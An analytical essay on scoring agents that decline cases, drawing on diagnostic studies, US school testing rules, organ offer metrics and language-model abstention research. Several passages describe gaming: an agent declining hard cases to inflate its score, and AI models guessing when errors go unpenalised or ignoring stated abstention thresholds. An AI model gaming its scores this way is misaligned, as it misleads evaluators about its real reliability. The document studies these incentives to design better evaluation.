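The results from the two prompts also show a weakness of counting non-answers as errors. With CA125, GPT-5 gave a verdict on 14 more masses, and overall it got four more right and ten more wrong. This counts as an improvement under intention to diagnose, because a wrong answer and no answer score the same. But a wrong "benign" may delay a patient's cancer treatment, while an inconclusive result gives her doctor a reason to keep looking.

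### Four ways to count a non-answer

The choice of rule can matter more than the quality of the test. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented trial of CT scans for lung cancer in which some patients cough during the scan. The sensitivity of the same scan ranges from 30% to 90%, depending on how the patients who coughed are counted. The paper recommends choosing the clinical question first and using it to determine the rule.

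| What happens to non-answers | Question it answers | Result for the Simple Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | When the method gives an answer, how often is it right? | 88.5% |
| Count them as errors | How often does using the method produce a right answer? | 66.7% |
| Report them separately | How often does it answer, and how good are the answers? | 75.3% answered, 88.5% of those right |
| Model them | How often would it be right if it always gave an answer? | 87.6%, under the assumption explained below |

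Dropping a case is reasonable if the failure had nothing to do with the patient. Shinkins and colleagues describe a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which researchers excluded five technical failures out of 747 scans after finding them unrelated to disease. The hospital can also easily repeat a scan after a technical failure. But another 111 scans, about 15%, were readable but ambiguous, and repeating those would probably have given the same result. CT was right for 99% of patients if we leave the ambiguous scans out, and for 84% if we keep them in the denominator.

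Reporting non-answers separately shows both how often an agent answers and how often its answers are right. For the bladder scans, an evaluator would report that CT gave a clear answer for 85% of patients and was right in 99% of those. Shinkins and colleagues worry that readers will remember only the more familiar accuracy figure. Two figures also can't rank one agent above another unless it is ahead on both, so a regulator who has to choose between agents still needs a way to combine the figures.

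Intention to diagnose multiplies a test's ordinary sensitivity by the share of diseased people who got a usable result. For the Simple Rules, that gives 79.8% × 67.1% = 53.5%. The case for modelling starts from the objection, made by Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, that this method understates how well a test can distinguish sick people from healthy ones.

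Their argument assumes that results are *missing at random*. Here, this means that among people with the same disease status, those without a usable result would have tested positive as often as those with one. If so, dropping the missing results leaves sensitivity and specificity unbiased. In simulations with a tenth of results missing in this way, dropping them gave nearly correct estimates, while intention to diagnose underestimated both measures by about 12% in relative terms.

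Ma and colleagues then re-analysed the 26 heart studies. Their model gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5%, almost the same as the figures from dropping the unreadable scans. Intention to diagnose gave 91.7% and 76.2%.

A model is still useful when dropping inconclusive cases gives nearly the same sensitivity and specificity, because dropping them can change the mix of patients. Without the 74 inconclusive masses, the share of malignant ones in the Bari study falls from 51.7% to 46.0%. That would distort an estimate of how likely a mass is to be malignant when the rules classify it as malignant, and it also affects overall accuracy. The overall accuracy of 87.6% in the table comes from taking the rules' sensitivity and specificity on the masses they classified and applying them to all 155 malignant and 145 benign masses.

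The assumption may well be wrong for heart scans. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, point out that unreadable results are a particular problem where arteries contain calcium deposits. If heavy deposits make some scans unreadable, lighter ones presumably make others harder to read. A doctor forced to interpret the unreadable scans would probably make more mistakes than usual.

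The assumption that answers are missing at random is even harder to defend when the agent decides whether to answer. An agent trying to score well will decline cases it expects to get wrong, so its results on the cases it answered will overstate how it would have done on the rest. An evaluator who drops the declined cases, or estimates their results from the answered ones, would reward the agent for declining.

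### When "inconclusive" leads to an expert

Intention to diagnose can seem too harsh on a cautious method, because it counts an inconclusive result as an error even if the patient later gets the right diagnosis. The makers of the Simple Rules intended an expert to examine patients with inconclusive results. The *ESGO/ISUOG/IOTA/ESGE Consensus Statement on preoperative diagnosis of ovarian tumours* cites a meta-analysis in which using the rules first, then having an expert assess the inconclusive cases, did as well as experts alone.

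In *Diagnostic Performance of Risk of Malignancy Algorithm (ROMA), Risk of Malignancy Index* (Ngu, Chai and colleagues, 2022), gynaecologists with only basic ultrasound training applied the Simple Rules to 690 women at four hospitals in Hong Kong. The rules classified 519 women, 486 of them correctly. An expert examined the other 171 and classified 130 correctly. The researchers also tried ROMA, a formula based on two blood markers and whether the woman has been through menopause, in place of the expert, and it classified 117 of the 171 correctly.

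| How the 171 inconclusive cases count | Right diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As errors | 486 of 690 | 70.4% |
| As the blood-test formula classified them | 603 of 690 | 87.4% |
| As the expert classified them | 616 of 690 | 89.3% |
| Dropped | 486 of 519 | 93.6% |

The objection is largely right about what happened to these women. Counting every inconclusive case as an error understates the accuracy of the rules and the expert together by 19 points, and dropping those cases overstates it by about four.

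The expert still made errors on the inconclusive masses, missing 15 of the 79 malignant ones (19%) and mistaking 26 of the 92 benign ones for cancer. These were probably harder cases than average, and Ngu and colleagues also used a looser definition of "expert" than international training standards do. They report that in an earlier study by Timmerman, Ameye and colleagues (2010), *Simple ultrasound rules to distinguish between benign and malignant adnexal masses*, experts detected 89% of the cancers that the rules had left inconclusive, compared with 81% in Hong Kong.

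All the rows in the table come from one formula. If a method gives *r* right answers and *u* non-answers in *n* cases, and whoever handles the non-answers next gets a share *c* of them right, the combined accuracy is

(*r* + *c* × *u*) / *n*

Here *c* is the success rate of the fallback. Intention to diagnose sets *c* to zero. Dropping the non-answers is the same as assuming that *c* equals the method's success rate on the cases it answered. In Hong Kong, that assumption would put *c* at 93.6%, but the expert's actual success rate was 76.0%.

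By the formula, if the same fallback handled each method's inconclusive cases, the Simple Rules would overtake both versions of GPT-5 in Bari once the fallback got more than about 43% of those cases right. Even a coin toss would be enough, since it would be right half the time. The rules would then reach 79%, compared with 77% for GPT-5 with CA125 and 78% without it.

The rules would have done better still with an expert as the fallback. The experts in Bari misjudged only ten malignant masses in total, so they must have been right about at least 41 of the 51 malignant masses that the rules left inconclusive. Together, the rules and the experts would therefore have been right for at least 241 of the 300 patients, or 80%.

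However, 74 patients would have needed an expert under the rules, compared with 13 or 27 under GPT-5. If the nearest expert is hours away or has a long waiting list, this difference could matter more than a few points of accuracy. Where there is no expert and nobody follows up, counting non-answers as errors may most fairly describe what patients get.

Crediting an agent with the expert's results for cases it declines also creates a way to game the score. An agent that always answered "inconclusive" would score as well as the expert while contributing nothing. The evaluator therefore has to report how many cases the agent declined or deduct points for each one.

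Sometimes an inconclusive result has the same consequence as a positive one. In the bladder study, patients with ambiguous scans would still have needed an examination with a rigid scope, so Shinkins and colleagues count those scans as positive when CT would replace the usual first examination. The share of positive results that are confirmed as cancer then falls from 99% to 58%, because the positives include more people who would have the invasive examination without having cancer.

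Counting unclear results as positive makes it easy for a test to find every sick patient. *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography* (2022) covers 100 patients with a narrowed heart valve, 84 of whom had at least one stretch of artery that CT couldn't show clearly. When the researchers treated those stretches as possibly blocked, CT had a sensitivity of 100%. But it cleared only 8 of the 70 patients who didn't have blocked arteries, so it would have spared very few people the invasive test.

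## What declining a case should cost

Every rule for counting declined cases determines how declining affects an agent's score. An agent trying to score well will weigh that effect against its chance of success, so an evaluator can work out in advance which cases a rule encourages the agent to take.

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of succeeding on a case. A success scores 1, a failure 0 and a declined case *d*, and the evaluator divides the total by the number of cases in the referral pool. Accepting the case adds *p* to the agent's expected total and declining it adds *d*, so the agent does best to accept when *p* is greater than *d*.

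### The same case under three rules

The accepted-case rate has no fixed *d*, because a declined case drops out of the denominator. If an agent has *s* successes in *m* accepted cases, accepting another case with success probability *p* changes its expected rate from *s*/*m* to (*s* + *p*)/(*m* + 1). The agent therefore gains only from cases where *p* is higher than its current success rate, *s*/*m*.

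An agent's average success rate rises as it declines harder cases. Suppose an agent has equal numbers of cases with 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chances of success, which average 60%. Declining the two hardest groups raises the average to 80%, and declining the 70% cases as well raises it to 90%. An agent that cared only about its average would keep only the easiest cases, but fees per case, contracts and professional duty usually stop real agents well before that.

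If declined cases count as failures, *d* is zero and the agent gains by accepting any case it has some chance of getting right. Agent B succeeds on 35% of hard cases, so each one it accepts adds 0.35 points to its pool rate on average. Even a case with a 1% chance of success would add 0.01 points.

Crediting the fallback outcome sets *d* to the chance that the next agent succeeds. B then gains by accepting a case only when it is more likely to succeed than the next agent. With the 30% fallback service from the earlier example, B should keep its 40 hard cases. If the next agent is instead a specialist who succeeds in 50% of those cases, B should decline them, because the specialist would achieve 20 successes to B's 14.

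| What a declined case scores | B accepts when | Successes per 100 cases, 30% fallback | Successes per 100 cases, 50% specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it leaves the denominator | *p* is above B's average | 57 (B declines) | 65 (B declines) |
| Zero | *p* is above zero | 59 (B accepts) | 59 (B accepts) |
| The next agent's result | *p* is above the next agent's chance | 59 (B accepts) | 65 (B declines) |

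The successes in the table include those of the fallback service or specialist. Only the last rule leads B to the better choice in both situations.

The evaluator can wait and record what happens to each declined case, so it doesn't need to know the fallback's success rate beforehand. Giving each declined case a fixed credit based on the fallback's average would be quicker, but B could exploit it. Suppose B would succeed in 45% of cases in one half of its hard cases and 25% in the other, while the fallback service would succeed in 40% and 20%. With a fixed credit of 30%, B would keep the first half and decline the second. Its score would be 60%, but only 58 of the 100 people would have a good outcome, one fewer than if B had kept everyone.

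Crediting actual outcomes still relies on B having some idea of how the next agent would do. A surgeon who never hears what happened to the patients she turned away can't judge this well, so the evaluator should report those outcomes to her.

### Credit for other people's work

The obvious objection is that B gets credit for the specialist's work. B is worse than agent A at both kinds of case, but it scores 65% with the specialist's help, while A scores 64% by handling everyone itself. With the same specialist, A would score 68% and lead again. But if only B's town has one, the ranking partly depends on whether a specialist works nearby.

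The evaluator can respond by deducting points for each transfer. If the deduction is *c*, the agent accepts a case when *p* is greater than the next agent's chance minus *c*. With a deduction of five points, a case sent to the specialist is worth 45% to B. That is still more than 35%, so B keeps referring its hard cases, but its score falls to 63%.

Ideally, the charge for declining a case equals what the transfer costs everyone else. If the specialist costs €1,000 more per case and the funder is willing to pay €20,000 for an extra success, the charge should be 0.05 successes. A much higher charge, such as 0.20, would recreate the problem of counting declines as failures, because B would keep hard cases that the specialist is much better at.

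Another solution is to score each accepted case by how much better the agent does than the fallback would have done, and each declined case as zero. This lowers B's expected score by the same amount whichever cases it accepts, so B's best choices don't change. By keeping the hard cases, B would gain two points when the fallback succeeds with 30% of them, and would lose six points when the specialist is available. B would get no credit for the specialist's successes, but the evaluator would have to estimate how the fallback would have done with the cases B kept. That requires a comparison group like the standard group in the French job-counselling trial.

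None of these prices stops an agent from parking a case after accepting it, as some of the French firms may have done.

### The 95% rule in American schools

The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 partially penalizes American schools for untested pupils. States must test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction's *Participation Business Rules* (2018) quotes the federal rule for calculating the share of proficient pupils. The denominator is 95% of all pupils or the number who took the test, whichever is greater.

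Suppose a school has 100 pupils, tests 80 and finds 60 proficient. Dividing by the number tested would give a proficiency rate of 75%. The federal rule requires dividing by 95, which gives 63%. This counts 15 of the 20 untested pupils as not proficient and leaves out the other five.

Those five leave room for gaming. If all 100 pupils took the test and 60 passed, the school would score 60%. If five who were going to fail stayed home, it would score 60 out of 95, or 63.2%. As long as at least 95 pupils take the test, the school, like an agent scored on accepted cases, gains by leaving out anyone whose chance of passing is below its average. The denominator doesn't shrink below 95, so further absences can't raise the score and may lower it. To get the highest score, a school would leave out exactly its five weakest pupils. The most it could gain is about a twentieth of its rate, which might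 still lift it over a cutoff.

The Illinois State Board of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example of how much the rule can matter. One school tests 97 of its 100 pupils and finds 40 proficient, which is 41.2%. Another tests 50 and finds 21 proficient. Dividing by the number tested puts the second school slightly ahead at 42.0%, but dividing by 95 lowers its rate to 22.1%. Illinois calculates both figures and uses the lower one for accountability. A school must also write an improvement plan if any group of its pupils stays below 95% participation for three years in a row.

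States apply the rule to groups of pupils as well as to whole schools. In North Carolina it covers each ethnic group, disabled pupils, English learners and poorer pupils, if the group has at least 30 members. A school with 500 pupils could leave 25 untested without a penalty, but if 40 of its pupils were disabled, it could leave only two of those untested. The state monitors smaller groups but doesn't report their participation.

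Special codes can widen the gap. In one of the department's worked examples, a school has 250 tenth-graders, and 25 of them count as participants but don't enter the proficiency calculation. The final denominator is 212, which gives the school a rate of 58.0%. If the state took 95% of the year group, the denominator would be 237 and the rate would be 51.9%.

Schools don't always choose which pupils miss a test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Educational Assessment and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act*, the federal law doesn't override state laws that let parents withdraw a child from testing. States must also explain how participation affects school ratings, so the consequences can differ by state. A school in a state where many parents object can therefore lose points for decisions it didn't make, although it can influence some of them. Illinois doesn't allow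 opt-outs and tells schools to arrange another session for absent pupils.

### How schools removed weak pupils

Schools had an incentive to leave pupils out before any such rule existed. After Florida introduced a new state test in 1996, schools could place pupils in special-education programmes whose pupils didn't count. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) found that schools then became more likely to reclassify poor and low-scoring pupils as disabled, mostly in low-income schools close to failing the state's standard. The data covered six large counties, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules*.

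David Figlio also looked at incidents in which a school suspended two pupils. Education Week (2006) reports that lower-achieving pupils were suspended for an average of 2.35 days and higher-achieving pupils for 1.91. The gap grew substantially around the time of the test, but only in grades where the results mattered for the school. Jay Greene, another education researcher, called the study valid but its effects relatively minimal.

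If an evaluator widens the denominator without penalizing exemptions, those being evaluated may exempt more cases, as schools did in Texas. Until 1999 the state left the scores of special-education pupils out of its school ratings. It then began to count them, but schools could still exempt these pupils from the test without a penalty to their rating. In *Included To Be Excluded*, Choi compared schools that had many special-education pupils with schools that had few, before and after the change. For each additional ten percentage points of special-education pupils in a school, their participation in the test fell by seven to ten points, and schools exempted the weakest pupils first.

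Average scores among special-education pupils rose, but Choi found no improvement when he followed the same individuals. Where the share of special-education pupils in a high school was 10 percentage points higher, the graduation rate was 0.7 points lower and employment at ages 25 to 29 was 1.2 points lower. These estimates assume that the two kinds of school would otherwise have followed the same trend.

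In 2001 Texas banned most of the exemptions, but it also introduced an easier alternative test that didn't count towards the ratings. Schools moved weak pupils to that test instead.

Choi's results are stronger than those of an earlier Texas study by Julie Cullen and Randall Reback (2006). As Choi describes it, they estimated each school's incentive from yearly changes in the required pass rate. Schools with more to gain were somewhat more likely to increase exemptions, but Cullen and Reback found no link between the incentive and the number of pupils exempted.

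Florida offers some evidence that penalizing exclusion works. From 1999, a school that got the lowest grade, F, twice in four years could lose pupils to other schools through vouchers. *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population* (Chakrabarti, 2011) compared schools that narrowly received a first F with schools that narrowly avoided one. In the first year, the threatened schools put an additional 0.31% of their pupils into a fourth-grade category for recent English learners, whose scores didn't count. In a school of 600 with 100 fourth-graders, that would be about two children, or 2% of the fourth-graders.

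Chakrabarti found no such increase in the special-education categories that were also excluded. Moving a pupil into one of those was expensive, partly because a separate programme gave every special-education pupil a voucher, so the school could lose the pupil and the attached funding. That expense plausibly explains the difference, but this is not proven, because the two kinds of category also differ in other ways, such as how easily a school can justify the label.

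### Penalties for wrong answers

Counting non-answers as failures rewards guessing, as GPT-5's extra verdicts in the Bari study showed. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

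An evaluator can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. Adam Kalai and co-authors proposed the following rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold stated with the question. The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

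This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

Some human exams use the same idea, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and, in earlier years, the American SAT. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes *t* equal to 20%, so a blind guess scores zero on average.

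Kalai and Nachum point out that deducting points for errors is equivalent to giving credit for abstaining. An agent that gets 1 for a right answer, *t* for no answer and 0 for a wrong one faces the same choice, so *t* is the same as *d*. If someone else will handle the unanswered cases, their success rate is a natural threshold. The expert in the Hong Kong study of ovarian masses got 76% of the inconclusive cases right, which corresponds to a penalty of about 3.2 points for each wrong answer.

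A penalty for errors can also change which method scores higher. In the study from Bari, the Simple Rules gave 20 fewer right answers than GPT-5 without the blood marker, but also 27 fewer wrong ones. The rules therefore score higher than GPT-5 once the penalty for an error exceeds 20/27, or 0.74 points. This corresponds to a threshold of 43%, the same as in the fallback calculation.

The right penalty depends on how much harm an error does, which varies between users. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that an evaluator should state the threshold even if it is somewhat arbitrary. Otherwise, scores partly reflect how closely each model's tendency to decline happens to match the unstated threshold.

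### Do AI models follow a stated threshold?

Stating the threshold only helps if the model acts on it. Kalai and Nachum's team tested four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on SimpleQA. All four declined more questions as the stated penalty for an error rose, but they still answered too many. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, every model's total score was negative, so it would have done better by answering nothing.

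In a November 2026 test, smaller models did not abstain more often when the threshold was stricter. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

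The models were mostly reacting to the wording of the prompt. A request to be brief cut abstention to 9%, and permission to abstain, with no threshold, raised it to 55%. An evaluator who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were being suitably careful.

Some of the decisions were also inconsistent. An agent that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a stricter one, unless the threshold itself changes its confidence. Without the abstention line, decisions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on 40% for one version.

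Poor self-knowledge probably doesn't fully explain this. Moon also showed the models their own answers along with the probability that each was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Some of them seemed to also weigh their own opinion of the answer, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the comparison.

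Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. On average, this released 46% of answers at a threshold of 50% and 4% at 90%. But when Moon derived the conversion from one set of questions and applied it to another, the results at a 75% threshold could be worse than answering nothing.

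Wording matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), instructions that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find wording that made it abstain reliably.

Training can do better than instructions alone. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters under penalties that varied with the stated threshold. When they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

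They also explain why earlier attempts failed. A common training method compares several answers to the same question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If the group contains only right and wrong answers, an error gets the same rescaled reward whether the penalty is one point or nine. He and colleagues removed the rescaling. Very large penalties then destabilised training, so they reduced all the rewards at high thresholds by a common factor, which leaves the best choice unchanged.

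In one such version, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*, so when *t* is 0.85 the model gains 0.15 or loses 0.85. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this rule but cautions that it only gives the model a reason to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and doesn't identify those cases. The same caution applies to human agents.

### Cases an agent should refuse

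The main danger in penalizing refusals is that agents will accept cases they should decline. For example, 60% of a group of very ill patients might survive the year without surgery, and 55% with it. If every declined patient counts as a failure, each operation adds 0.55 to the surgeon's expected score and each refusal adds nothing. The surgeon then scores highest by operating on everyone, and five more patients in every hundred die than if none had surgery. Counting declined patients who survive as successes would avoid this, because each refusal would add 0.60.

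Overload can have a similar effect. Suppose B has a fixed number of staff, and accepting its 40 hard cases would reduce its success rate on its 60 easy ones from 75% to 70%. B would then succeed with 42 easy cases and 14 hard ones, 56 in total. If declines count as failures, B will accept the hard cases, because declining them would leave it with only 45 successes. But the fallback service would succeed with 30% of the hard cases, or 12, so declining them would bring the overall total to 57.

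If an evaluator can't follow declined cases, it can protect proper refusals by fixing a list of exclusions in advance. Excluded cases count in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the agent neither gains nor loses by declining them. Illinois excludes pupils who are in hospital or a locked facility. North Carolina excludes pupils with a state-approved medical exception. An ordinary absence counts as a missed test.

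Who grants an exclusion matters as much as which exclusions are allowed. In Texas, a committee of parents and school staff decided whether to exempt a special-education pupil, and the school's rating depended on that decision. Florida left 18 of its 21 special-education categories out of school grades, which gave schools many labels to choose from. The grounds for an exclusion should predate the agent's involvement, as under intention-to-treat scoring, and ideally appear in someone else's records that an auditor can check.

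The exclusion also has to hold if the agent takes the case anyway. Otherwise a surgeon could operate on excluded patients and ask the evaluator to count only those who recovered.

A general allowance, like the 5% in the school-testing rule, avoids arguments about individual cases but is too generous to some agents and too strict for others. A school of 100 with two pupils in hospital could also omit three weak pupils, while a school of 100 with eight in hospital would have three of them counted as failures. Illinois removes the pupils in hospital first and then applies the 95% to the rest. This is fairer to the second school, but it lets the first omit four weak pupils without a penalty instead of three.

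## Auditing declined cases

An exclusion list protects a score only if somebody checks that the excluded cases belong on it. Auditors can do this by reviewing a sample of an agent's refusals. The agent can still refuse cases it shouldn't take, because it is penalized only for refusals it can't justify.

### From a log of refusals to a score

An audit has five steps:

1. The agent logs every decline when it happens, with a reason from a fixed list. Nobody can overwrite an entry, so a correction goes in as a new line.
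2. After the scoring period, the auditor draws a random sample from the log.
3. Reviewers judge whether each case met the acceptance criteria that applied at the time. They don't know which agent declined it or how it turned out, because a reviewer who knows that a patient died will more readily agree that the case was hopeless.
4. The auditor finds out what happened to each sampled case after the agent declined it.
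5. The auditor applies the sample's results to every declined case, and so to the score.

Including some cases that the agent accepted keeps reviewers from assuming that it declined every case they see. The share of accepted cases that reviewers would have declined also gives a rough idea of how strict they are.

Suppose agent B now has 10,000 referrals. As before, it accepts 60% of them and succeeds with 75% of those, which makes 4,500 successes, and it declines the other 4,000. To estimate the share of wrongful declines, *p*, to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

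*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

cases. If *p* is around 20% and the margin is five points, that is 0.6147 / 0.0025, or 246. If reviewers find 49 wrongful declines among the 246, then about 800 of the 4,000 were wrongful, give or take 200.

| How B's 4,000 declines count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All leave the denominator | 4,500 / 6,000 | 75% |
| The 800 wrongful ones get the fallback's 30% success rate, the rest leave | 4,740 / 6,800 | 70% |
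| The 800 wrongful ones are failures, the rest leave | 4,500 / 6,800 | 66% |
| All are failures | 4,500 / 10,000 | 45% |

With the margin of 200 cases, the 66% becomes a range of 64% to 68%. Agent A, which takes everyone, would still score only 64%, because its denominator includes hard cases that the reviewers would have let it refuse. The auditor has to remove such cases from A's record too. If A had the same pool, this would raise its score to 75%, well ahead of B.

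If two reviewers each spend half an hour on a case, 246 cases take 246 hours of reviewer time. An auditor with many agents to check could start with 62 cases per agent, enough for a margin of error of ten percentage points, and review more only for agents whose first batch looks bad.

### Reviewers' mistakes and agents' incentives

Reviewers will get some cases wrong. Suppose they recognise 80% of wrongful declines but also condemn 10% of proper ones. If a fifth of the declines are wrongful, they will condemn 24% of the sample. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

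true share = (share condemned − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (24 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 20%. Without the correction, an agent that never wrongly refused a case would appear to do so 10% of the time. The correction also widens the margin of error to more than seven points, and getting it back to five would take about 570 cases.

In practice the auditor can only estimate the error rates. Having two people read each file shows how consistent they are, but their agreement rate can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who each faulted a fifth of the files at random would agree on 68% of them, so an agreement rate of 80% would be only 12 percentage points above chance.

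For an audit to deter wrongful declines, the expected penalty has to exceed what the agent gains from one:

audit probability × detection probability × penalty > gain

The sample includes 246 of B's 4,000 declines, so each has about a 6% chance of being audited. If reviewers recognise 80% of wrongful declines, B has about a 5% chance of being caught for each one, so the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter it. For an agent with only 400 declines, a sample of the same size would raise that chance to 49%, and a penalty of just over twice the gain would be enough.

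Very large penalties are hard to defend when one in several of the declines judged wrongful may be a reviewer's mistake. The last step of the audit allows a smaller penalty per case. Each wrongful decline in B's sample represents about 16 in the log, and if B is penalized for all 16, the penalty for each needs to be only 1.25 times the gain. Honest agents would still be penalized for false alarms unless the auditor corrected for them.

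### Organ offers in the United States

When a donated organ becomes available in the US, a computer ranks the matching patients and the procurement organisation offers the organ to their hospitals in turn. Here, each case is an offer of one organ to one patient, and the agent is a *transplant programme*, a hospital's team for one kind of organ. A programme that declines an offer must give a reason, and since December 2021 it has chosen from a more detailed list of codes. *Early Evaluation Of The Impact Of Change In UNet Organ Refusal Code* (2022) covers almost 565,000 refusals in the 45 days after the change.

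No team of reviewers could judge a useful share of declined organ offers for every transplant programme. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) instead uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a typical American programme would have been to accept each offer. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the national transplant network (OPTN), reports in *New Pre-Transplant Performance Metric Now in Effect, Offer Acceptance Rate Ratio* that the network began monitoring programmes this way on July 27, 2023.

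Until 2022 the network judged programmes only by survival in the year after a transplant, and critics said this made them too cautious. *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System* (Shepherd, 2021) explains why the network's committee chose offer acceptance over wider measures. The committee rejected survival measured from listing because too much of the result was outside a programme's control. It rejected an intention-to-treat analysis starting before listing because the network had no authority to collect the data.

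Jamieson and Snyder, in *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System Proposed Metrics*, give the formula:

offer acceptance ratio = (accepted offers + 2) / (expected acceptances + 2)

The expected number is the sum of the model's probabilities for all the offers. The model accounts for the donor, the patient, the distance between them and how many others had already turned the organ down. The added twos pull the ratio towards 1 for programmes with few offers, so that one or two decisions don't make them look extreme.

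Suppose a kidney programme receives 2,500 typical offers. Programmes nationally accepted 0.76% of kidney offers in Shepherd's figures from late 2020, so the model would predict 19 acceptances. If the programme accepts four, its ratio is (4 + 2) / (19 + 2), or 0.29.

The committee reviews an adult programme if there is more than a 50% probability that its ratio is below 0.30. The threshold for children's programmes is 0.35. This programme would probably be under review, while one that accepted half as many organs as expected would not. Shepherd says the committee wanted to concentrate on outliers, and on 2020 data the adult rule would have flagged 14 of 590 programmes. The committee starts a review by writing to the programme to ask about its practices, and there is no automatic penalty. Programmes in a milder "yellow zone" are offered help, which they can decline.

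### Which refusals count

SRTR's *Technical Methods for the Program-Specific Reports* (2026) counts an accepted offer that doesn't lead to a transplant as a decline, but excludes offers of organs that no programme accepted. This protects programmes from blame for refusing unusable organs, but it also means that refusing a usable kidney lowers no programme's acceptance ratio if every programme refuses it. Similarly, comparing neighbouring job-placement firms can't reveal parking (neglecting clients who are hard to place) if all the firms do it.

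Programmes can also filter out certain offers before they arrive, and those offers don't count either. Suppose the kidney programme filters out 1,500 offers that each had a 0.2% chance of acceptance under the model. Its expected acceptances fall from 19 to 16 and its ratio rises to 6 / 18, or 0.33, which is probably enough to avoid review without accepting another organ.

Jamieson and Snyder reply that filtering can lift a poor ratio towards average but not necessarily above it, because an unlikely offer adds so little to the expected number of acceptances. The programme in this example filtered out 60% of its offers and raised its ratio by 0.05. Real data give their view some support. In *Use of Offer Bypass Filters under the Circular Kidney Allocation System*, Yu, King and colleagues (2024) cite their earlier finding that kidney centres with stricter filters didn't have higher acceptance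 ratios. The network also wants programmes to filter out organs they would never take, since each pointless offer delays the next one.

The log itself may be wrong, which is a harder problem. HRSA (2025) wrote to the network in December about "open offers", in which a programme accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no". HRSA also found refusals that had later been changed to "bypassed", which removes the offer from the ratio. HRSA didn't accuse anyone of changing records to improve a score, but the final data contain only the latest response, so an auditor who sampled from such a log wouldn't know which refusals were missing.

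Procurement organisations also increasingly depart from the ranked list to place an organ quickly. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that the share of liver allocations made out of sequence rose from 5% to 18%. Centres that accepted more livers this way had higher adjusted acceptance. They may be more willing to take organs, but the current scoring rules would favour them anyway, because acceptances still count after an organisation starts to skip the list, while refusals don't.

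### Have hospitals accepted more organs?

In January 2023, before the rule applied, OPTN (2023) counted 36 cases in which an adult or children's programme would have crossed the threshold for offer acceptance. *Spring 2025 MPSC Metrics Overview* (Schnellinger and Shepherd, 2025) reports that 25 of 731 active programmes were over the threshold by spring 2025. Seventeen of the 25 were already under review or had left review within the past year. The two counts aren't quite comparable, and programmes can also avoid being over the threshold by filtering offers.

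Schnellinger, Gauntt and Noreen-Burns (2024), in *Enhance Transplant Program Performance Monitoring System Two Year Monitoring Report*, compared organ use and transplant failures after the network approved its new measures in December 2021 with projections from earlier trends. Hospitals used a larger share of the available livers, lungs and, to a lesser extent, hearts than projected. Kidney use matched the projection, although kidney programmes refuse the largest share of offers. Transplanted organs failed within a year no more often than projected, and kidneys failed less often, so there was no sign that hospitals had begun to accept organs they should have refused.

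This is weak evidence about the effect of the ratio itself. The data end in June 2024, eleven months after the ratio took effect, and the differences in organ use tended to be smaller when the researchers started the comparison in July 2023. The researchers had no comparison group, and the earlier trends include the pandemic. The network also ran an improvement project in 2023, and OPTN reports that more of the project's participants raised their ratios than other programmes did. Hospitals that join such a project may already want to accept more organs.

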